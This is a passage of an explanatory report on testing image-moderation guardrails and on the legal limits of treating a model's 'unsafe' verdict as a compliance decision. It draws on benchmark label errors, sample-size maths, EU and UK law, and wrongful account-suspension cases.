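The gap between the two results suggests that people often misapply a detailed policy even when they would recognize the correct answer if shown it. A model that reads every clause carefully could therefore score above 88%. Scores above about 95% would mean less, because a model would have to match some labels that reviewers rejected. The 95% may be too high, since people who see an answer first tend to find it reasonable.

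The labels in VisionHarm-T have a different weakness. Xu and colleagues used an image classifier to find likely harmful pictures in LAION-400M, then checked each picture's suspected category with four vision-language models and kept only the pictures that all four confirmed. This removes many wrong labels, but it may also remove the hard cases. Suppose the four models all confirm only 600 of 1,000 harmful images. A guardrail that catches 95% of those 600 and half of the other 400 has a recall of 95% on the benchmark but 77% on all the harmful images.

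One of the four voting models, InternVL2.5-8B, is also SafeVision-8B's base model, so SafeVision may have started with an advantage on the selected images. SafeVision itself voted in later rounds of data cleaning, with increasing weight. If that cleaning included the test images, the 92.0% partly measures SafeVision's agreement with its own earlier votes.

However, agreement among the four models doesn't guarantee that an image is easy. InternVL2.5-26B, another of the voters, later classified about 65% of the harmful test images as safe when it had to choose a category from the full policy. Either the change of question greatly affected its answers or the team's keyword matching misclassified them. If the models readily answer yes to leading questions, they may also have approved some wrong labels.

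Label errors distort measured recall most when violations are rare. A random sample of 10,000 marketplace uploads would contain about 10 violations. If labellers wrongly marked 1% of the permitted pictures as violations, they would add about 100 false ones. A guardrail that flagged only the 10 real violations would then have a measured recall of 9%. A second check of every picture marked as a violation would remove most of these errors. Such errors could also have lowered the recall measured in the Bluesky study (22%), whose coauthors labelled the posts.

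### How many images a score needs

Even with perfect labels, a test on a small number of images gives an imprecise score. If a model has a measured recall of r on n violating images, the 95% confidence interval extends on either side by roughly:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

If a model catches 80 of the 100 violating images in a test set, its measured recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The true recall could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes four times as many images.

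The formula fails when a model makes no errors, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n images is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n, so a perfect result is still compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3/n.

| Violating images | Margin at 80% recall | Possible miss rate after no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±16 points | 12% |
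| 100 | ±8 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±4 points | 0.75% |
| 1,600 | ±2 points | 0.19% |

SafeVision found all 26 images of animal cruelty in its test set, but its true miss rate on such images could still be about 11%. It found 12 of the 15 self-harm images, a recall of 80% with a confidence interval from about 55% to 93%. Only the self-harm images count towards this recall, so the test set's total of 2,454 images doesn't narrow the interval.

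Reusing images also makes a test smaller than it looks. PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy of 86.3% on familiar policies comes from 1,000 instances but only 130 images. The margin of error would be about 2 points with 1,000 unrelated images, but closer to 6 if the model tended to be either right or wrong about an image under every policy. Song and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.0 for this result, but that measures how much the score changed when they reran the same model on the same test. As they explain, it does not cover uncertainty in the labels or in how they divided the data.

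### Choosing slices when there are too many

Twelve languages, five image styles and ten categories of violation make 600 combinations. Testing each with 100 violating images would take 60,000 images. If one upload in a thousand is violating, a random sample would need about 60 million uploads to include that many, and some combinations would still have almost no examples.

An operator can start with a small test that uses two images for each of the 600 combinations of language, category and style. The 1,200 images include 100 for every language, 120 for every category and 240 for every style, which is enough to reveal a serious weakness in any one of them. Two images are too few to score a single combination, but they can suggest where to look. A model with a recall of 90% would miss both images in about six of the 600 combinations by chance, so a double miss is a reason to collect more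 images of that kind before concluding that the model is weak there.

A screen with two images per combination will not detect moderate problems. If recall in one combination is 70% instead of 90%, the model will still miss both images only 9% of the time. The operator should therefore add more images for combinations where a miss would do the most harm, where there are many uploads, or where earlier evidence gives reason for doubt. There is reason to doubt performance on Thai text inside pictures because the published image results for guardrails such as Nemotron 3.5 and SEA-Guard are in English.

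Evaluators will not think to list some important slices in advance. Grouping a model's errors by similarity, as Qu and colleagues did when they discovered the problem with grids, can reveal a few of them. A slice found this way needs to be tested on new images, because reusing the errors that pointed to it would make the model look worse than it is.

### A test before opening in Thailand

Suppose the second-hand marketplace bans guns and all blades. It expects 20,000 uploads a day in Thailand, about 20 of them prohibited, and its staff can handle 100 false alarms a day. The false positive rate can therefore be at most about 0.5%. The figures are invented.

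The marketplace has no Thai traffic yet, so it invites some sellers to a pilot in which staff must approve every listing. The site records the guardrail's verdicts but doesn't act on them. To measure false alarms, it randomly samples 5,000 pilot uploads. The sample will include only about five violations, too few to measure recall, so the site also collects 600 prohibited pictures. Some come from listings that staff rejected during the pilot, and Thai sellers create the rest to resemble what a real seller might upload. The site doesn't use the guardrail's verdicts to choose these pictures, because that would exclude the violations the guardrail misses.

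Three people label the pictures. All of them live in Thailand and use local second-hand sites. They work from the Thai version of the rules and can't see the guardrail's verdicts. Two of them check every picture that the third marks as prohibited. Disputed pictures go to the person responsible for the policy, and the marketplace calculates the scores with and without those pictures.

The prohibited pictures form three groups of 200. The first group contains photographs in which the weapon is visible. The second contains photographs that show only a closed box or bag, with Thai text in the picture offering a weapon for sale. The third contains drawn posters and screenshots that advertise weapons.

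Before the test, the marketplace chooses a threshold using other images, then fixes it along with the model version and policy text. It requires at least 170 correct flags out of 200 in every slice, as good evidence that recall is above 80%. A model with a true recall of 80% would reach 170 less than 5% of the time, while one with a true recall of 90% would reach it about 99% of the time. The marketplace allows at most 16 false alarms among the permitted pictures in the random sample, because with 17 the true rate could plausibly exceed 0.5%.

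The results might look like this:

| Check | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon visible in a photograph | At least 170 of 200 | 184 |
| Weapon offered only in Thai words | At least 170 of 200 | 121 |
| Posters and screenshots | At least 170 of 200 | 172 |
| False alarms in the random sample | At most 16 | 9 |

The launch cannot go ahead because of the 121, which an overall score could easily have hidden. If 90% of real violations were visible weapons and the other two groups made up 5% each, overall recall would be about 90%. Sellers would soon change that mix if they learned that photos of a closed box pass moderation.

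To find the cause, the marketplace can test the guardrail on English versions of 100 pictures from the failed slice, and on the originals with the Thai words typed into the prompt. If the guardrail does well in both cases, it can recognize the offer but can't read Thai from pixels, and a separate text-recognition program might solve the problem. The marketplace could also open with people checking every picture that contains Thai writing. Any new version of the guardrail needs to be tested on new pictures, because staff who have studied the 79 misses could fix those without fixing the general weakness.

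### Whether a broader benchmark would be enough

Small sites might reasonably ask why each of them should do this work. If a well-funded group built a benchmark with every major language, style and category, everyone could look up the answer. Such a benchmark would help a great deal, especially if it published a score for every slice. An operator could then estimate its own recall by weighting the published figures:

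$$\text{recall on the site} = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

Here r_k is the model's recall on slice k, and w_k is that slice's share of the violations on the site. A marketplace where half the violations are offers written in Thai would get a very different total from one where such offers make up 5%.

But the weights have to come from the site's own traffic, and the published recall applies only if the benchmark's labels follow the site's rules. A benchmark could include several sets of rules, as PolicyShiftBench does, but each added factor multiplies the number of images needed. Four sets of rules and three levels of picture quality would turn the 600 combinations into 7,200, or 720,000 violating images at 100 per combination, and a site's rules could still differ from all four sets.

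A popular public benchmark also loses value over time. Developers train on its images or adjust their models until the score improves, after which it reveals little more than a held-out split. Sellers also find new products and new ways to disguise old ones. With a broad benchmark, the marketplace might have known about the weakness in Thai text before its pilot and chosen another guardrail, but it would still need people in Thailand to label some of its own listings under its own rules.

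## Why a model's output is not a compliance decision

Suppose the guardrail eventually passes every check in Thailand, then flags a photograph of a folding knife, and the marketplace removes the listing. The "unsafe" label does not establish whether the marketplace was entitled to remove the listing, which the seller may want to know, or whether it deals properly with illegal goods, which a regulator may want to know.

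### Scores, labels, actions and compliance decisions

When people talk about a moderation system's "decision", they could mean any of four things:

| | Example | Where it comes from | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.87 for "weapon" | The model | The object is a pen |
| Label under a policy | "Violates the ban on blades" | The score, a threshold and the policy | The policy exempts antiques |
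| Action | The site removes the listing and suspends the seller | The site's software or staff | Suspension is too harsh for a first mistake |
| Compliance decision | "We have met our legal duties in this case" | A person or company that answers for it | Nobody told the seller why the listing disappeared |

A site can break the law even when the score, the label and the removal are all correct, for instance by giving the seller no reasons where the law requires them. Conversely, a site that removes a harmless listing by mistake, explains the removal, and restores the listing after a complaint may have met all its duties. A guardrail's accuracy affects how often such mistakes occur, but it doesn't determine whether the site complies.

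### The argument in premises

The case against treating a model's output as a compliance decision runs as follows:

1. The legality of an image often depends on facts that the image does not show, such as consent, age, intent or place.
2. A model applies the policy text it receives, which may not state the law.
3. The model's error rate in the setting may be unknown.
4. A compliance decision needs someone who can give reasons, hear an appeal and answer for the result.
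5. Therefore, a model's output is not by itself a compliance decision.

The need for accountability is enough to show that a model's output is not a compliance decision. The points about missing facts, policy text and error rates explain why ignoring that need would be risky, but those problems are not inevitable. An operator can measure its error rate, write the law into the policy and give the model more context. Doing all of this well would make the output much better evidence of whether an image is legal. Even if a company adopted every verdict automatically, the decision would be the company's, and a court or regulator would hold the company responsible for it.

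The gap between policy and law is usually deliberate. In a consultation document, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, notes that services may remove more than the law requires if their terms make this clear. The marketplace bans kitchen knives that shops can legally sell, so "violates the policy" can be the correct label for a lawful picture. A policy can also be too lenient, for example if its author forgot that a second country bans some of the goods.

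### An intimate image and consent

A woman might take a photograph of herself and share it on a site for adult content, and a former partner might later post the same file without her consent. An image guardrail gives both postings the same score because the pixels are identical, although only the second posting may be a crime.

The problem remains when the pictures differ. Suppose the site receives 1,000 such photographs, and former partners posted 30 of them without consent. If nothing visible sets the 30 apart, the guardrail can flag all 1,000 and wrongly remove 970, or flag none and miss all 30. Any threshold in between would flag roughly the same share of each kind, so about 3% of the flags would be correct, however well the guardrail is trained on images.

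The OSA Network, a group that works on the UK's Online Safety Act, points out that content on its own is not a criminal offence, whereas certain behaviour connected with it is. The basic English offence of sharing an intimate image shows how little of the evidence is in the picture:

| Element of the offence | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|
| The picture shows a person in an intimate state | The image |
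| The user shared it intentionally | Upload records |
| The person shown did not consent | That person's account, messages |
| The user did not reasonably believe that they consented | Messages, the users' history |

A system that also received captions, complaints and messages could provide some information about the other three rows. The missing facts are therefore a stronger objection to image-only guardrails than to automation in general.

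A site that bans all nudity can correctly remove all 1,000 photographs under its own policy without considering consent. But the site hasn't established that anyone committed an offence, so it would have no basis for reporting the 1,000 users to the police.

An image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented to its publication. Under the US Take It Down Act of 2025, that person can tell the platform. Since May 2026, covered platforms have had to let people report intimate images of themselves, including realistic fakes, published without their consent. A valid request includes a statement that the person believes in good faith that they didn't consent to publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. It isn't liable for a good-faith removal even if the image turns out to be lawful, so it doesn't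 have to decide whether anyone committed a crime.

Software can find copies of an image, but a person has to report it first, so reporting needs to be easy. Moon (2026), in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, reports that the Board suggested several ways to make it easier for ordinary people to report sexualised deepfakes. The Act's weakness is that it provides no appeal for someone whose lawful picture is removed after a false request.

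### A father's photographs for a doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen penis because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. The doctor used them to diagnose an infection. The father's phone backed the photographs up to Google, whose AI flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material, and Google disabled his account two days after he took them. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) calls him Mark and describes a second father, in Houston, to whom nearly the same thing happened a day later.

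Police investigated both men and cleared them. The San Francisco investigator wrote that the incident "did not meet the elements of a crime". Mark appealed to Google, later adding the police report, but did not get his account back.

The case suggests that decisive facts can lie outside the image. Google's head of child safety operations said that reviewers had not detected a rash or redness in Mark's photographs. But the messages to the doctor also contained evidence of a medical purpose. The Houston detective quickly cleared the other father after seeing his messages to the paediatrician.

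Mark's case also shows that a company's rules can differ from criminal law. Google told him that his content severely violated its policies "and might be illegal", and it stood by its decisions even after the police found no crime. Google was free to set stricter rules than the law, but its report to the authorities was supposed to rest on the legal definition, and the police disagreed that the content met it.

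Google had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which Mark thought was probably an innocent family moment. The police had access to everything in the account and found no crime, but outsiders can't tell how much the video affected Google's decision.

Nobody outside Google could say how common such errors were. *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material* reported about 270,000 account suspensions in half a year and an "incredibly low" false positive rate. Google attributed that rate to comparing uploads with confirmed material, but Mark's photographs were new. If 0.1% of the suspensions were mistaken, about 270 people would have lost their accounts.

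Simply adding human review would not have solved the problem in this case, because Google's human moderators had already agreed with the AI's flag. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, therefore blamed Google's employees as well as its algorithms. Mark also appealed through a form, but Google rejected his first appeal without further explanation. Reviewers and appeal forms are of little use if nobody considers new evidence or explains the result.

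According to an update in Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices*, neither father recovered his account, although one retrieved some of the data Google had given the police. A mother in Colorado got her account back after four months, but only once the newspaper had raised her case with Google.

Google now describes a more graduated process, in which its staff review all newly identified abuse material before acting and may examine the surrounding content. The user may receive a warning, lose some services or lose the whole account, depending on how serious the violation is. Google reviews appeals up to twice, and the user can add information the second time. This chance addresses what went wrong in Mark's case more directly than the initial human review, which his photographs had probably already received.

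Even a correct label can lead to the wrong conclusion about a person, because it does not show what they knew or intended. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained abuse images. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he remained locked out of his accounts for months.

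### What the laws require

The most detailed rules are in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists as in force. The table summarises the DSA from the text that the Council of the EU (2022) published, along with three other laws:

| Law | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, article 15 | Online intermediaries, except most small firms | Public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation |
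| DSA, article 17 | Hosting services of any size | Clear and specific reasons for removing or demoting content or suspending an account |
| DSA, article 20 | Online platforms, except most small firms | A free complaints system, with decisions that qualified staff supervise and that do not rest on automation alone |
| DSA, article 42 | The largest platforms | Reports every six months, with accuracy indicators for each official EU language in which they use automation |
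| GDPR, article 22 | Organisations that use personal data | No solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, apart from listed exceptions |
| UK Online Safety Act, section 192 | User-to-user and search services | Judgements about content based on all relevant information reasonably available |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms for users' content | Removal of a reported intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request |

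None of these laws imposes a blanket ban on removing pictures automatically, but the DSA requires human involvement when a user complains. It also gives users access to independent bodies that try to settle disputes, and users can still go to court.

Article 17 requires the reasons to include the facts behind the decision, any use of automation, and the law or contract term that the content breaks. The output "Unsafe, category 4" identifies neither a law nor a contract term unless somebody has connected category 4 to a clause in the site's terms. A site that removes a knife listing under its own ban should cite the ban and not suggest that the seller broke the law.

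The DSA treats compliance as a matter for the whole organisation. The largest platforms need compliance officers who are independent of operations, and outside auditors give an opinion on whether the company has met its obligations. A guardrail's test results could be evidence in such an audit, but they could not show, for example, that the complaints system works.

As adopted in 2016, article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) allows solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When a decision rests on a contract or consent, people can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. Removing one knife listing probably isn't significant enough for article 22 to apply, but closing a trader's account might be.

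The EU's Court of Justice has also limited how far a company can rely on the distinction between a score and a decision. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding about a contract. The same reasoning could extend to a moderation score if staff approve nearly every suspension based on it.

Section 192 of the UK Act explicitly covers judgements that providers make through automated systems. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence may succeed. This is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court. A model's output can form part of the basis for the inference, but the judgement remains the provider's. Ofcom consulted in March and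 April on changes to its guidance about these judgements (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

If Mark's case happened in the EU today, these laws would only partly help him. Article 22 of the GDPR probably wouldn't apply, since a person had confirmed the flag. Article 17 of the DSA would entitle him to proper reasons for the decision. Article 20 of the DSA applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so it might not cover a private photo backup.

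### Accuracy figures by language

Article 42 is the reason that Meta publishes error indicators for each official EU language, such as the reversal rates of 5.9% for Slovenian Facebook posts and 23.1% for Italian ones in the first half of 2025. A reversal rate depends on more than the number of errors:

$$\text{reversal rate} = w \times c$$

Here w is the share of removals that were wrong, and c is the share of those wrong removals that Meta later reversed (assuming it reversed no correct ones). If 30% of removals were wrong in both languages, Meta would get the published rates by reversing 77% of the errors in Italian and 20% of those in Slovenian. Moderation would be equally inaccurate in both languages, but Slovenian users would be worse off despite their lower published rate.

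Article 42 asks for "indicators of accuracy" but doesn't require platforms to estimate w, or the share of violations they miss, from random samples.

The breakdown covers only official languages of EU member states. The marketplace would learn nothing from it about Thai, and it leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which many people in the EU speak. Meta's published rates also combine different kinds of content, so they don't separate out errors on images that contain text. A platform can therefore meet the reporting duty without publishing the number that a particular group of users needs.

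### Too many images for people to check

The strongest practical objection is the volume of reports. In the United States, companies report child abuse material to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. In 2021, the CyberTipline received 29.3 million reports, or about 80,000 a day, and had 40 analysts. An even split would have given each analyst 2,000 reports a day, or one every 14 seconds of an eight-hour shift. In practice, most reports concern images already in circulation, and the staff concentrate on possible new victims.

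No one seriously proposes checking every upload by hand. Even York and McSherry (2026), critics at the EFF, accept this in the title of *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, which adds that accountability must keep pace.

The volume of uploads justifies automated sorting and many automated removals, but it doesn't rule out having people review complaints. At a threshold of 0.9, the marketplace in the earlier example removes 1,200 of every million uploads. If a quarter of the sellers complained and each complaint took ten minutes, staff would need 50 hours to review them. Many sites could provide that time, although it wouldn't help sellers who don't know how to complain.

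### Machines that make fewer mistakes than people

Another objection is that requiring human review may make moderation worse. Meta reports that its new systems make fewer mistakes than human reviewers. Aswad and colleagues add that automated moderation could give users better explanations and reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material.

If a machine is more accurate than human reviewers in a given setting, that is a good reason to let it make the first decision. An operator that kept a less accurate human process just to have a person involved would harm more users. But higher average accuracy doesn't give the woman in the intimate photograph a reason why her complaint failed, or anyone who can change the result.

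A model can also be more accurate on a task that is narrower than the legal one. It may be better than any person at recognising a breast or comparing two files, but neither task establishes whether the person shown consented. A fair comparison would give the model and the reviewers the same information and check both sets of answers against the facts that later emerged.

### Written rationales

Some guardrails, such as LlavaGuard and Nemotron 3.5, can write reasons for their verdicts, which are useful to auditors. If the reason given is a blade but the listing's picture contains only a pen, an auditor can identify the mistake much faster than from a score of 0.87. Hundreds of reasons that cite the wrong clause would reveal a problem with the policy text.

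A rationale can also supply part of a statement of reasons under article 17: what the picture shows and which rule the site applied. The operator has to make sure the description is true and add the action taken, its duration where relevant, the role of automation and the ways to challenge the decision.

The reason in a model's explanation may not be what produced the verdict, even if the explanation is fluent. An auditor can test this with matched pairs of images. If the stated reason for blocking a street photograph is a visible licence plate, the auditor can blur the plate and run the model again. If the verdict doesn't change and the new stated reason is something that was also visible in the original photograph, the first explanation was at best incomplete.

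Song and colleagues warn against treating model outputs as legal or compliance advice. The warning also applies to the rationales a model writes, because a written rationale does not make anyone responsible for the decision.

### Matching known illegal images

The argument that a model's output is not a compliance decision is hardest to defend when a person has already judged the same image. In hash matching, a program computes a hash, a short string of characters that acts as a file's fingerprint, and looks it up in a database of hashes of known illegal images. A match repeats an earlier human finding.

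In July 2026, the Eleventh Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in *United States v. Brillhart* on a police officer's warrantless viewing of a file from Richard Brillhart's Google account. Google had reported the file after a hash match, without anyone at the company opening that copy. US law allows police to repeat a search that a private party has already made, provided that they learn nothing significantly new. The court held that the hash match was such a search because a Google employee had earlier examined the same file in another user's account and classified it as child pornography.

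Five other appeals courts have divided on the question. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits agree with the Eleventh. The Second, Fourth and Ninth compare the file to a container that nobody had yet opened. They also hold that searching a stranger's copy doesn't remove a suspect's own right to privacy.

For exact copies, the technology is extremely reliable. The Eleventh Circuit cites a manual that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash by coincidence at about one in nine quintillion. That figure concerns only whether the files are the same. The chance that a matched image is illegal is:

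$$P(\text{illegal} \mid \text{match}) \approx P(\text{same image} \mid \text{match}) \times P(\text{original finding was right})$$

Even with a perfect hash, if 1% of a database's entries are mistaken, about 1% of matches will be wrong, or more if the mistaken entries are popular pictures.

On Facebook, a reviewer wrongly added a cartoon criticising the Colombian police to a bank of prohibited images. The system then correctly matched copies of the cartoon and removed them wherever it found them, which spread the reviewer's mistake. Of the 215 people who appealed, 98% won, according to Robertson's *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken*.

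A pending US lawsuit concerns a similar failure with far worse consequences. William Lawshe stored legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud. According to a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit* (2025), two of his images matched entries on a list, one tagged "apparent" and the other "unconfirmed". The vendor reported both, and police arrested him. He alleges that anyone who looked would have seen that the people were adults. He also alleges, according to the court order on Justia, that the companies report matches "instantly" and without human review.

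The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Verizon denies being told which images are unconfirmed and warns that the ruling could discourage companies from reporting abuse. If Verizon is right about the tags, it relied on an earlier human finding without being told that the finding was tentative.

Some systems also match altered copies, which makes them more useful but weakens the guarantee that two files are the same. The EFF cites figures from LinkedIn, which uses one such system, PhotoDNA. LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to EU authorities over matches in the second half of 2021, and manual review confirmed illegal material in 31 of them (41%). The numbers are small, and they don't show whether the other 44 cases came from bad matches, bad database entries or disagreement about the law.

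Whether a match is enough also depends on the offence. Almost no one may legally possess an image of child sexual abuse, so an earlier finding that an image is illegal also applies when it is posted again. With an intimate picture of an adult, the person shown may have consented to one posting and not to another. McGlynn, a British law professor, nevertheless objected to draft Ofcom guidance under which services would assess each post of such an image separately. She argued that platforms should have to remove an image once they know it is non-consensual.

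Her objection is reasonable. Once a woman has reported a picture, a stranger who reposts it is unlikely to have her permission, and investigating each repost would leave the picture online for longer. A match can then justify removing the picture immediately, but it is weaker grounds for punishing the user, who may not have known that she hadn't given permission.

Classifiers for new material don't have this foundation. As the court described Google's process, an employee looks at a suspicious file if its hash doesn't match. Brillhart therefore lends little support to acting on a guardrail's score alone. The court also left open whether a private search needs any human involvement.

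### How well people correct machine errors

Most of these laws and objections lead back to human review, so it matters how good the reviewers are. The marketplace's figures show how demanding the task is. At a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail flags 900 violations and 29,970 permitted pictures per million uploads. Suppose reviewers see every flag and judge 95% of each kind correctly:

| | Violations removed | Permitted pictures removed | Share of removals that are right |
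|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 900 | 29,970 | 3% |
| One reviewer | 855 | 1,499 | 36% |
| Two reviewers who must both agree | 812 | 75 | 92% |

One careful reviewer prevents more than 28,000 wrongful removals, but most of the remaining removals are wrong. A second reviewer fixes that only if the two make their mistakes independently, which they won't if both see the same photograph of a child without the messages to the doctor.

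Reviewers may also be inclined to accept a verdict they are shown, which may partly explain why people agreed with more of PolicyShiftBench's labels when they could see them. A reviewer who sees "unsafe" beside a picture may not be giving an independent opinion.

Reviewers reversed nearly all of the appealed removals of the Colombian cartoon but upheld Google's flags on the two fathers' photographs. Review can also miss violations. In a case from June 2026, a journalist complained about an Instagram account, and Meta at first removed only an abusive accusation against her. A second review found two posts that showed a bullseye over her face, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*.

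These individual cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often reviewers are misled by a model's wrong verdict. An operator can measure this for its own reviewers by adding images with known labels to the review queue, some with a false verdict attached and some with no verdict. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would show how much false verdicts reduce reviewers' accuracy.

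Regulators are starting to ask how much review is enough. In May 2026, Ofcom announced that it would recommend that certain services use hash matching to detect intimate images shared without consent. Under the UK government's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services*, providers would weigh the severity of harm to the people shown against the effect of a wrong decision on the uploader. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications released draft guidance on human review* (2026) lists separate draft guidance on what proportion of matches people should review. According to MLex's *Platforms told to use detection tech against non-consensual intimate images in UK* (2026), the changes to the codes were due to take effect in autumn 2026 if Parliament approved them.

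In the journalist's case, the Oversight Board upheld the account ban but asked platforms to give detailed reasons, disclose the role of automation, let users explain their appeals in writing and prioritize human review in borderline cases. A written explanation lets users tell the person deciding about facts the image doesn't show, such as a doctor's request.

The Oversight Board is preparing guidance for the whole industry and announced the research for it in October, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. It has also invited evidence on when to pass cases to people, how appeals should work, and how to test and audit the models, including on images and in languages with little training data. The Board may learn a good deal about Meta's error rates from its access, but outsiders will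 be able to check its conclusions only if Meta publishes results too, as Aswad and colleagues urged in March.
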